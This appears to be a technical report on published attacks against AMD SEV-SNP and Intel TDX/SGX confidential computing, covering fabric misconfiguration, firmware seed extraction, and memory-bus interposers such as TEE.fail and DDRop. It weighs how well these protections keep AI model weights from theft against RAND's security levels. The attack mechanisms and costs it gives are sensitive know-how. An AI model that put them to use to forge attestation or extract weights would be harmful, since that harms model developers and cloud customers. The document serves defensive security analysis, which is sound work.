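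Giersfeld and colleagues used this to switch off the RMP checks that normally apply to devices. A graphics card under the hypervisor's control could then alter a guest's context page. The debugging attack succeeded in all 100,000 trials. About half succeeded on the first attempt, taking 1.3 milliseconds on average. The slowest needed 18 attempts and took 25 milliseconds. Forging a measurement took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

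The researchers confirmed BreakFAST on a Zen 4 chip and a Zen 5 chip. Unlike Fabricked and Mior, it doesn't need a malicious BIOS. Giersfeld and colleagues report on the project's web page that AMD accepted that the attack was within its threat model and issued an advisory. The agreed publication date was 12 May 2026, more than seven months after the researchers reported the flaw.

*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) broke the assumption that the secure processor and the main cores see the same memory. A core's cache often holds newer data than the memory modules, and the fabric normally ensures that every processor reads the latest version. The attack uses a setting that lets the hypervisor exclude the secure processor from this arrangement. The secure processor then reads outdated values, and data left in a core's cache can later overwrite what the secure processor wrote.

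The attack gave the researchers read and write access to a guest that had passed attestation, with a 100% success rate. They also used Staleus to cancel individual writes inside a guest. In one test, the guest's kernel generated random data for a program, but the program's buffer kept its old contents. If a guest created its transport key from these old contents, the customer might be able to guess the key, which would expose the weight key on its way from the broker.

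Staleus worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5 but not on Zen 3. AMD acknowledged the flaw and assigned it CVE-2025-54509, but had not yet provided a firmware fix when the paper was written. The researchers suggest blocking the hypervisor's access to the setting. The attack doesn't apply to Intel's TDX or Arm's CCA, which don't rely on a separate secure processor in the same way.

### Extracting the secret behind attestation

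An attacker with a chip's signing secret can forge attestation reports without running a confidential VM. In May 2026, AMD published a security brief on the first step of an attack that extracts this secret from Milan, its third generation of EPYC chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) carried out the whole attack in software on an EPYC 7413.

AMD uses a chain of hashes to tie each signing key to a firmware version. In simplified form, with one layer of firmware, the chip starts from a root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

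S_255 = root seed

S_{v−1} = H(S_v)

H is a one-way hash function and v is the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255. The chip derives its signing key from the seed S_v and erases the seeds for higher versions before the firmware starts. Someone who takes over version 3 can calculate S_2 from S_3, but can't calculate S_4. Someone with the root seed can calculate the seed for any version, including one AMD hasn't released.

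The attack combined two flaws. Milan's start-up code doesn't properly check firmware after decrypting it, so an attacker can load an old version and run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a bulletin in 2021. AMD couldn't repair the start-up code because it is permanently built into the chip, so it raised the security version of later firmware instead. A machine's reports would then show whether it was running the vulnerable version.

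Shen and Qin found the second flaw in the fuses that store the root seed. AMD stops firmware from reading those fuses but not from writing to them, and the researchers could recover the seed by changing the fuses and observing the effects. An attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to replace the server's firmware, which many servers allow remotely through their management controller.

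This defeats AMD's 2021 fix. The attacker runs vulnerable firmware to get the seed, then signs reports as if the chip ran the latest version, so raising the minimum version doesn't help either. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on an earlier vulnerability it had already disclosed. That reply is unconvincing, since the earlier vulnerability is permanent and the seed lets attackers hide that they exploited the vulnerability.

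In the example, the customer could extract the seed from the server the developer registered. They could then write and sign a report with the approved measurement, the registered chip identifier, the broker's current challenge and a transport key of their own. The signature would be valid, so the broker would send them the weight key and they could decrypt the model file on any computer. The developer should not release weights to a Milan server whose owner it doesn't trust.

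Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decryption, so this way of running code on the secure processor doesn't work on them. Shen and Qin demonstrated the seed extraction only on Milan.

### Reading data left in the processor

SKYFALL reads guest data that remains in the processor's cache after the guest has stopped using it. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws made public in July 2025 that leak data through the timing of instructions.

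To save time, an AMD processor predicts where in the cache it will find the data for an address. It bases the prediction on a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data. It corrects the mistake, but an attacker can learn something about the data from the timing. *SKYFALL* shows that the hashes also cover physical addresses and memory that only the processor uses, which lets an attacker target data that ordinary programs can't address.

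The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, also found that AMD's earlier defences missed a case. A hypervisor can deliberately make a guest fail to start after the processor has copied part of the guest's saved registers into the cache. The processor doesn't then clean up as it would after a normal stop, so the hypervisor can recover the values.

SKYFALL needs control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. In tests on EPYC server processors, the researchers recovered a guest's register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. An attacker couldn't change an attested kernel this way, but the researchers say a hypervisor could use a known technique to advance the guest in small steps until the key appeared.

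The attack reads data but doesn't alter the guest or forge reports. In the example, the weight key would be the obvious target, because it is short and passes through the registers while the guest decrypts the model. Copying a trillion weights this way would be much harder. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 (microcode is low-level code inside the processor), and planned to send the platform firmware to server makers in November.

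### Disturbing the guest while it runs

SEV-SNP relies on the guest carrying out its own instructions correctly, even though the hypervisor schedules it and delivers its interrupts. Researchers had broken this assumption before the recent attacks on the RMP.

CacheWarp, from 2023, used a faulty processor instruction that discards cached data without saving it to memory, so the guest lost its latest writes and continued with older values. An attacker could use this to redirect a program or gain administrator rights inside the guest. The effect resembles the replay attack that the RMP is meant to prevent, but CacheWarp worked without changing the RMP.

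Heckler and WeSee, two attacks from 2024, exploited how a guest responds to interrupts. A guest runs a handler whenever an interrupt or exception arrives, and the handler may change registers or memory. The hypervisor could send false ones at the right moment to make a legitimate handler change them in harmful ways. WeSee faked the exception that a guest uses when it needs the hypervisor's help, for instance with the CPUID instruction. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to isolate parts of the guest from such attacks.

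In *StackWarp*, published in January 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found that the host can change the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP guest on AMD's Zen processors. The stack pointer is a register that holds the address of a program's current working data. The host changes it by using a special circuit that the processors have to track its value. The program then uses data from the wrong place or returns to the wrong instruction.

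The flaw comes from poor coordination between the two logical cores that share a physical core when simultaneous multithreading is on. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. They also got past password checks in OpenSSH and sudo, and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. An attacker who can run code in the kernel could read the weights directly.

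AMD released microcode updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025, before publication, and planned updates for some embedded chips in April 2026. Turning off multithreading also blocks the attack but reduces speed somewhat. SEV-SNP lets a guest's owner forbid multithreading in the launch policy, so the developer can enforce this without trusting the customer to do it.

A host can also attack a guest through the data it supplies at boot. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, which hides code in hardware-description tables that the host gives the guest. The launch measurement doesn't cover these tables, so an approved guest can run the attacker's code and still produce the expected report.

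### The patch record

The table shows the main attacks and the state of their fixes as of December 2026. All except the Milan extraction require control of the hypervisor while a guest runs.

| Attack | Further access needed | Chips | What the attacker gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | None | EPYC | Altered guest data and control of programs | AMD issued microcode |
| Heckler and WeSee (2024) | None | EPYC | Altered guest behaviour | Isolation inside the guest recommended |
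| RMPocalypse (2025) | None | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Reading, altering, forged reports | AMD released fixes in October 2025 |
| StackWarp (2026) | Multithreading on | Zen | Altered guest behaviour, stolen keys | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | BIOS | EPYC | Reading, altering, forged reports | AMD has fixed it |
| BreakFAST (2026) | A device such as a graphics card | Zen 4 and 5 | Reading, altering, forged reports | AMD issued an advisory |
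| Milan seed extraction (2026) | Server firmware | Zen 3 | Forged reports for any firmware version | None; AMD declined to act |
| Staleus (2026) | None | Zen 4 and 5 | Reading, altering | CVE assigned; firmware fix still needed when the paper was written |
| Mior (2026) | BIOS and a PCIe device | Zen 5 tested; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Reading, altering, forged reports | Firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
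| SKYFALL (2026) | None | EPYC | Reading | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The table covers only AMD. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to test Intel's routing, but found that the checks were undocumented and the code was closed. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that the more than 200 vulnerabilities Intel and AMD disclosed in November included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable.

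### Is the design unsound?

Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all misused the same network inside the chip, AMD's Infinity Fabric, which is the best evidence of a basic design problem. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that AMD built the fabric for servers whose BIOS and hypervisor were trustworthy. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but still lets them configure parts of the fabric, and fixing one setting at a time does not resolve that conflict.

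The number of settings also makes the fabric hard to check. Schlüter and Shinde counted about 7.4 million readable registers on a Zen 3 chip, 10.2 million on Zen 4 and 8.6 million on Zen 5, excluding those that returned only empty values. Many have no public documentation, and a wrong access can crash the whole server. A restart takes about five minutes, so in the worst case, testing one of the 4,096 blocks of registers would take two and a half years, and testing every bit in that block would take 80 years. The researchers found other settings that divert the secure processor's traffic, but couldn't turn them into a working attack.

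The context page is another weakness because it relies on the RMP alone. AMD protects a guest's saved registers with a check value, and a similar check on the whole context page would have exposed the altered ciphertext in Fabricked and BreakFAST. It might not have stopped Staleus, which restored a complete, previously valid version of the page.

AMD has fixed most of these flaws with firmware or microcode, without replacing chips. The fixes also raise the version numbers in attestation reports, so the developer can require them. This requirement still works against the RMP attacks, because they forge the guest's measurement without stealing the key that the chip uses to sign for a particular firmware version, but it does not work against the Milan extraction.

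Defenders of SEV-SNP can also point out that an ordinary virtual machine is much easier for a host to read. The Mior paper acknowledges that its attack gives a host nothing new against ordinary virtual machines. Against a confidential VM, the host first needs an unpatched flaw and the skill to use it. But less skill is needed after publication, because researchers released their code for several of these attacks.

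The need for full control of the host does little to protect the developer in the example, because the customer has that control from the start. Patching is also harder when the operator may be the attacker. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their clients do so that they can install the fix. In the example, the customer would install the new BIOS and might get details of the flaw before the developer did.

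Judging by the attacks so far, it is reasonable to keep using SEV-SNP on newer chips with current patches, but not to assume that a patched server will stay secure. More attacks through the Infinity Fabric are likely. When one appears, a cautious developer would withhold the weight key until the server has the fix. For a flaw like Mior, where AMD scheduled platform firmware for the month after the attack became widely known, the customer might be unable to use the model for weeks.

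## What can someone with access to the server hardware do?

AMD can patch most of the software flaws in SEV-SNP, but someone who can open the server can exploit weaknesses that last longer because they are in the memory encryption itself. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor can't detect when old ciphertext has replaced current ciphertext. Between 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that used these weaknesses, with equipment costing from under $10 to about $1,000. Four used an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker also has to control the host's software, as the customer in the example does.

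### How old data passes for new

Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. The toy cipher from the earlier encryption formula shows what happens without it. At address A, where the tweak is 0011, the value 0101 encrypts to 1001 and 0100 encrypts to 1110.

Suppose the guest stores 0101 at A to record that its lease is valid. The broker then refuses to renew the lease, and the guest writes 0100 to record that it must stop. If an attacker keeps the new ciphertext from reaching the memory module, the module still holds 1001. Once the value has left the processor's cache, the guest has to read it from memory:

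D_K(1001 ⊕ 0011) ⊕ 0011 = D_K(1010) ⊕ 0011 = 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101

The key and the address haven't changed, so the old ciphertext decrypts to the old value and the guest keeps running on a lease that the broker has refused. The RMP stops the hypervisor from doing this in software but doesn't check the contents of memory.

### Why server chips gave up freshness

Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. The first version ran on PC chips and guaranteed freshness, meaning the processor could detect old data put back into memory. Each block of protected memory had a counter that rose with every write, and the processor used the counter in both the encryption and an authentication code. Old ciphertext failed the check because its code had been computed with an old counter value.

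An attacker could also restore the old counter, since the counters were in main memory too. SGX therefore used a counter tree, in which each level of counters protected the level below it and the root never left the chip.

The tree gets expensive as memory grows. Suppose each 64-byte node holds eight counters and its own authentication code. The first level then takes up an eighth as much space as the data, the second a sixty-fourth, and so on:

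1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

For the one-terabyte model, that comes to about 143 GB, not counting the authentication codes for the data. The tree also grows from 8 levels for 512 MB to 12 for a terabyte. A read may have to check a counter at every level, and a write eventually changes one at every level. Keeping recently used counters on the chip reduces the resulting delay but doesn't remove it.

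Intel dropped the counter tree when it brought SGX to servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back, made to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. TDX and SEV-SNP have no counter tree either.

### Two addresses for the same memory

BadRAM (2024) needed no interposer. A memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size, which the server reads. BadRAM changed the stored size to one larger than the module's real capacity. The extra addresses had no memory behind them, so they led to cells that already had another address. For example, the RMP might close physical page 700,000 to the hypervisor but leave its second address open, which would let the hypervisor save the guest's ciphertext and put it back later.

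*Rogue Memory*, a summary of the research, puts the attack's cost at under $10 and reports that it worked with both DDR4 and the newer DDR5 memory. An earlier attack, MemBuster, needed about $170,000 of equipment. Intel's TDX and its server version of SGX already checked at startup for the memory aliases this attack relies on. Asad and colleagues note that AMD added a similar check in response.

Battering RAM (2025) got past these startup checks. Its interposer cost under $50 and behaved normally while the server started. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could then flip a switch to make it redirect protected addresses to other locations. The interposer worked only with DDR4 memory.

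The results differed because the platforms use keys differently. Server SGX encrypts all enclaves' memory with one key, so an attacker could use one enclave to decrypt another's data. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) read and wrote plaintext this way and extracted the key behind the server's SGX attestation. Each SEV-SNP guest has its own key, which rules out that method. However, the researchers could still forge attestation reports and plant lasting back doors in guests on AMD systems with the latest firmware.

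Intel (2025) replied that it had not promised protection against such attacks and would not issue a CVE. It added that TDX's cryptographic integrity mode offers some protection against aliasing on newer Xeon processors.

### Listening to the memory bus

WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without altering it. The interposer passes a copy of the traffic to a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. An attacker can then use the ciphertext side channel, recognising secret values by their repeating ciphertext, even when ciphertext hiding is enabled.

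The WireTap attack, published in September 2025, targeted SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a member of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack required under $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes to obtain a key for signing SGX reports. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and received the secret seed that the network shares among its members.

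A month later, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, and therefore to Intel TDX and AMD's Zen 5 chips. The researchers bought outdated logic analysers second-hand and built the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

On Intel servers, the researchers attacked the enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. When the enclave signs, it processes a secret number a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group of bits. The researchers matched the ciphertext of each lookup to an entry in the table, which revealed the bits. One signature was enough to recover the key. The Ritual essay gives a time of about 15 minutes, whereas Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack.

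Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP guest on Zen 5, even though OpenSSL's code was constant-time and the chip supported ciphertext hiding. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected and restates the company's position that physical attacks are out of scope.

Sources disagree about the cause of these attacks. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, attributes WireTap and Battering RAM to missing integrity and freshness protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article, attributes those two attacks and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption, which produces the repeating ciphertext. Each explanation fits only some of the attacks. An eavesdropper can match repeated ciphertext even if every value is fresh, so freshness checks alone would not have stopped WireTap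 or TEE.fail. Battering RAM changes what the processor reads, so it depends on missing integrity and freshness protection. The counters in the original SGX addressed both problems, because they also changed the ciphertext on every write.

### How one stolen key affects other machines

Someone with a machine's certification key can create attestation keys and sign reports for any computer, even one with no confidential computing hardware. TEE.fail demonstrated this with a forged TDX report full of nonsensical measurements, which Intel's standard verification accepted at the highest trust level.

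Suppose the developer's broker releases the weight key to any up-to-date Intel server. Fifty honest customers keep their servers locked away, and all their guests work as designed. A stranger then buys one server, extracts its signing key at home, and signs a report containing the approved measurement. The broker sends the stranger the same weight key it gave the customers, so the key is exposed even though none of the customers' machines was attacked.

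In Secret Network, for example, all the validators, the computers that run the network, share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. This exposed the confidential data of the whole network, which had a market value of $57 million.

Accepting only registered chips would keep out the stranger, but not the owner of a registered server.

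### Borrowed GPU attestation

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation without attacking a GPU. If an attacker can forge the CPU's attestation report, a remote user has no reliable evidence that anyone checked the GPU or that the work runs on it.

The researchers showed this with dstack, software from the company Phala that runs packaged programs in TDX guests. They presented a valid NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. A notebook server and a chat interface for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

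The GPU report was genuine, so revoking the GPU's certificate would not have addressed the cause. The verifier needs proof that the GPU and the guest belong to the same session.

### DDRop

The DDRop attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) uses an interposer to stop selected writes from reaching memory. *DDRop* reports that the parts for each interposer cost $159 when building ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else in software. The team has publicly released the designs and firmware.

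DDR5 organises its commands differently from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop instead exploits DDR5's error handling. It causes the memory module to treat a write command as faulty and discard it. The interposer also blocks the error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to interfere with DDR5 traffic in this way, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail because it runs at the memory's full speed, while TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus to suit old laboratory equipment.

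The TDX attack targets the secure page tables, which the TDX module keeps in ordinary memory, encrypted under the guest's key. When the module sets up a new page table, it fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page still holds ciphertext that the attacker prepared in advance. The module then relies on mappings that the attacker chose.

The attacker does this to a guest of their own. That guest can then map its memory to any physical address on the server, including addresses that hold other guests' data. The researchers report that this step works every time. They used it in two ways:

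- To read another guest's memory, they corrupted the record that holds its debug setting, much as Fabricked and BreakFAST did on AMD chips. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. The host can then copy the victim's memory and restore the original record, which leaves the victim's attestation status unchanged.
- To forge attestation, they changed the record of their own guest. The attacker's guest has the key to this record, so they could write any launch measurement they chose. The TDX module then issued a valid report that described a trusted guest.

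Which of these works depends on TDX's integrity mode:

| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reads another guest's memory | Yes | No |
| Attacker switches on another guest's debugging | Yes | No |
| Attacker forges the launch measurement of their own guest | Yes | Yes |

Cryptographic integrity protects other guests because the attacker's guest can't create a valid authentication code under their keys. Like logical integrity, it doesn't detect stale data.

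The forged measurement would probably be enough to steal a model. A broker would receive a report from a genuine TDX module on the registered server, with current firmware and the approved measurement. Every field would pass the broker's checks, so the broker would send the weight key to a guest that the attacker wrote.

The published results for AMD are more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can make SEV-SNP guests use stale data, but they report debug access and forged attestation only for TDX. The attack uses the hypervisor's interfaces for moving protected memory, so it doesn't need a bug in the guest's software. Neither the RMP nor ciphertext hiding detects a missing write.

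The table compares the five attacks.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Main platforms | What the attacker gained | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Altered memory module, under $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | SEV-SNP | A second route to protected memory | AMD added a startup check |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Active interposer, under $50 | DDR4 | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | Plaintext and attestation secrets on SGX; forged reports on SEV-SNP | Intel issued no CVE and pointed to cryptographic integrity |
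| WireTap (2025) | Passive interposer, about $1,000 | DDR4 | Server SGX | A key for signing SGX reports | Intel issued no CVE |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD guest | Both companies called it out of scope; AMD planned no fix |
| DDRop (2026) | Active interposer, $159 in parts | DDR5 | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP | Debug access and forged reports on TDX; stale data on SEV-SNP | Researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing |

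### Should the threat model include physical attacks?

Intel and AMD say they never claimed that their server designs would withstand these attacks. Intel cites its 2021 paper, which said that the newer memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against replay. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the machine is guarded. Asad and colleagues agree with the vendors, arguing that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude them.

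Physical security at a large cloud provider is a serious obstacle. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get the interposer past these, fit it to a live server and collect the results, probably with help from several people who might talk. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and argues that removing the host from the trust boundary is the wrong goal. She says the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. In her view, a provider wouldn't order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could ruin the business.

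The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff control the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker could get in:

- A technician, administrator or contractor with access to the racks could install an interposer.
- Someone in the supply chain could add one, or swap in an altered memory module, before the server goes into service.
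- Law enforcement or a government could compel the operator to give access.

Guards work for the operator, so they offer little protection when a government compels the operator to cooperate. The Ritual essay probably overstates how easily a government could do this. It cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023 as evidence that secret orders are routine, but it defines these letters as demands for records. An order to install hardware in a server would need some other legal authority. The essay also suggests that chipmakers could be forced to hand over root keys, but calls this speculative.

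The low cost of the equipment weakens one of the vendors' arguments. AMD justified its exclusion partly by the resources needed to attack the memory bus, and Asad and colleagues still mention specialised equipment. That argument was reasonable when the equipment cost $170,000, but it now costs $159, so the only real obstacle is getting access to the server.

Excluding physical attacks is still defensible for a large public cloud, as long as the provider tells its customers that they are relying on its guards. It makes much less sense when the operator is the suspected attacker. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. The customer in the running example has the same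 opportunity to extract secrets.

### Restoring freshness

A counter tree would address the cause of DDRop, but it can't be added to current chips. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so freshness would require new processors. It would also take up memory and time on every server that used it.

A counter tree that covers only part of memory might have acceptable overhead. The TDX attacks worked by corrupting page tables and guests' control records, which take up far less space than the guests' own data. A small counter tree over those structures should block the published methods of gaining debug access and forging measurements. An attacker could still make a guest read its own stale data, such as an old lease record. To stop eavesdropping as well, the chip would have to use the counters in the encryption itself, as the original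 SGX did, and would need them for all protected memory.

### Detecting tampering

The startup alias check is a simple form of tamper detection. It detects the altered memory module used in BadRAM, but Battering RAM evaded it by waiting until after the check to begin the attack. A check for unusually slow memory might detect TEE.fail's equipment but would miss DDRop.

Tamper-resistant chips offer limited help. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into its silicon. The feature appears to be meant for Versal Gen 2, a family of programmable chips, not for EPYC server processors. It also wouldn't stop an interposer, which sits outside the processor package and never touches the chip.

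A sealed case with sensors could cover the memory modules, but it would need a way to report that someone had opened it, and the server's owner would have plenty of time to study the case. Moving main memory inside the processor package, as GPUs already do with their HBM, would remove the socket where an interposer fits, but it would also make the memory harder to expand or repair.

### Proving where a machine is

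Because the hardware can't resist a physical attacker, other proposals are designed to show that the machine is somewhere safe. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two designs for doing this with a "Proof of Cloud", which is cryptographic evidence that a guest runs on hardware in an identified provider's facility.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) lets a verifier check that a guest is running on a server in the provider's fleet. Each server generates an identity when the provider installs it, and the provider signs a statement that this identity belongs to its fleet. The guest's attestation report includes the same identity, so the verifier can compare it with the one in the signed statement. If the owner resets the server to its factory state, the server gets a new identity and the old statement no longer applies.

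Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), from the research company Flashbots, links the guest's report to a second root of trust, a security chip called a TPM that the infrastructure's owner controls. It also checks the hypervisor's integrity and measures response times, which can expose an attacker who relays requests to a distant machine. DCEA covers more threats than POE but would be harder for providers to integrate.

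At the time of the Ritual essay, Google Cloud's TDX reports contained no signature tying the machine to Google's premises. Google publishes the firmware its guests use, and the essay points out that anyone could run it on their own server and produce a report that looks the same. Azure does provide such a link, but its attestation covers a layer of Microsoft software that outsiders can't match to its published source code. The tools for POE had not yet been released.

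Both designs rely on the provider's honesty and record-keeping. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed server out of the data centre, and the server would keep passing checks until its endorsement expired or the operator updated the inventory. Short-lived endorsements would reduce that period but wouldn't help against an operator who keeps renewing them.

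Proof of location would have stopped the stranger with the second-hand server, because the stranger could not have obtained an endorsement. It would not help if the suspected attacker is a customer who keeps the server on their own premises, since it would only confirm that the server is there.

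## How far does this protect model weights from theft?

A confidential virtual machine protects weights while a model runs on a server that someone else controls. A thief could instead bribe an employee, copy a poorly guarded backup, or tamper with the guest's software before anyone measures it. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, published the usual framework for comparing these threats in a report on securing model weights.

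RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. The vectors fall into nine categories: unauthorised code, stolen passwords, flaws in access controls, less secure copies of the data, AI-specific attacks, eavesdropping, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and bribery or extortion.

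The experts also rated how feasible each attack vector was for five levels of attacker. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states or state-sponsored groups, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A confidential VM directly addresses only a few of the nine categories.

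### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights in storage as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Keep the weights on servers, never on laptops |
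| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let no more than 20 people make copies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Use confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights that aren't in production on an isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought that SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

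They did agree overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND attaches three conditions to its use at SL4:

1. The TEE protects against physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights is created inside the TEE and stored only there.
3. The TEE runs only audited, signed code, specified in advance, that outputs nothing except the model's response.

Current servers don't meet the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs lacked physical protection, and the interposer attacks have since shown that AMD's and Intel's server processors lack it too. Guarding the building can make up for this only if the guards aren't working for the attacker.

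The developer's key broker in the running example doesn't meet the second condition, because it holds the weight key outside any TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording effectively requires a key service inside the TEE. They point out that this is hard to build if the TEE has no permanent storage, because the service must then run constantly and keep its keys in encrypted memory. The developer could come closer to RAND's condition by running the broker in a separate confidential VM, so that the key passed only from one TEE to another.

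The third condition is the most achievable, since it depends on careful software engineering and auditing.

### What has changed since 2024

RAND called confidential computing on GPUs nascent and possibly not ready for production. By mid-2026, researchers were running models across eight B200 GPUs in confidential mode with only a few per cent less output. Over the same period, the equipment needed for a physical attack became cheap enough for an individual to buy.

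The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is working on SL5, the top level. In a talk in May 2025, its co-lead Lisa Thiergart said the group aimed to give US AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5.

Thiergart also estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, now a year and a half old, and Thiergart said no company had stated it publicly. If it was roughly right, many of these companies had more basic work to do before confidential computing became their main concern. For example, Thiergart said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

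In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. RAND's levels depend on a link between an attacker's budget and abilities, which this help would weaken.

RAND's broader *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. It is less useful for the problem in the running example. Its page on confidential computing lists products such as AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the interposer attacks contradict. A developer deciding whether to send weights to a customer should rely on the stricter conditions from 2024.

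### Which theft routes does it close?

The table applies when the developer has set everything up properly, meaning that the guest runs with ciphertext hiding on a patched server, the GPUs are in confidential mode, and the broker releases the weight key only after attestation.

| Theft route | Effect of a confidential VM | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A curious cloud administrator looks in the guest's memory | Closed | Ordinary host tools can't read private pages |
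| An attacker takes over the hypervisor | Narrowed | The attacker also needs a flaw in the hardware or firmware |
| A thief steals a disk | Closed | The disk holds only encrypted weights |
| An attacker exploits a bug in the serving software | Untouched | Code running inside the guest can read the weights |
| A malicious insider can approve code | Untouched | The insider can approve a guest that leaks the weights |
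| An attacker poisons the build | Narrowed | Reproducible builds can reveal a program that doesn't match its source |
| Someone has physical access to the server | Narrowed | Stolen memory modules are useless, but an interposer can defeat the protection |
| A user copies the model's behaviour through its outputs | Untouched | The user needs only the answers |

Ordinary encryption provides most of the protection for weights on a stolen disk, and RAND expects it even at SL1. The confidential VM adds to this by keeping the decryption key from the host.

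After the developer fixes a bug in the serving software (the program that loads the model, receives prompts and returns answers), the old version remains a risk for as long as the broker accepts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired guest with a known flaw, pass attestation, and exploit the flaw once the weights arrive. The customer in the example could keep a copy of the old image, so the developer has to remove that image's measurement from the broker's policy as soon as it learns of the flaw.

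Attestation restricts some insiders. An engineer who can log in to the server but can't change the approved measurement is in much the same position as a curious administrator. But someone who can approve code or edit the broker's policy can bypass the hardware protections completely. RAND's measures against this are procedural. At SL3, at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and at SL4, reviewers have at least 24 hours to object. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

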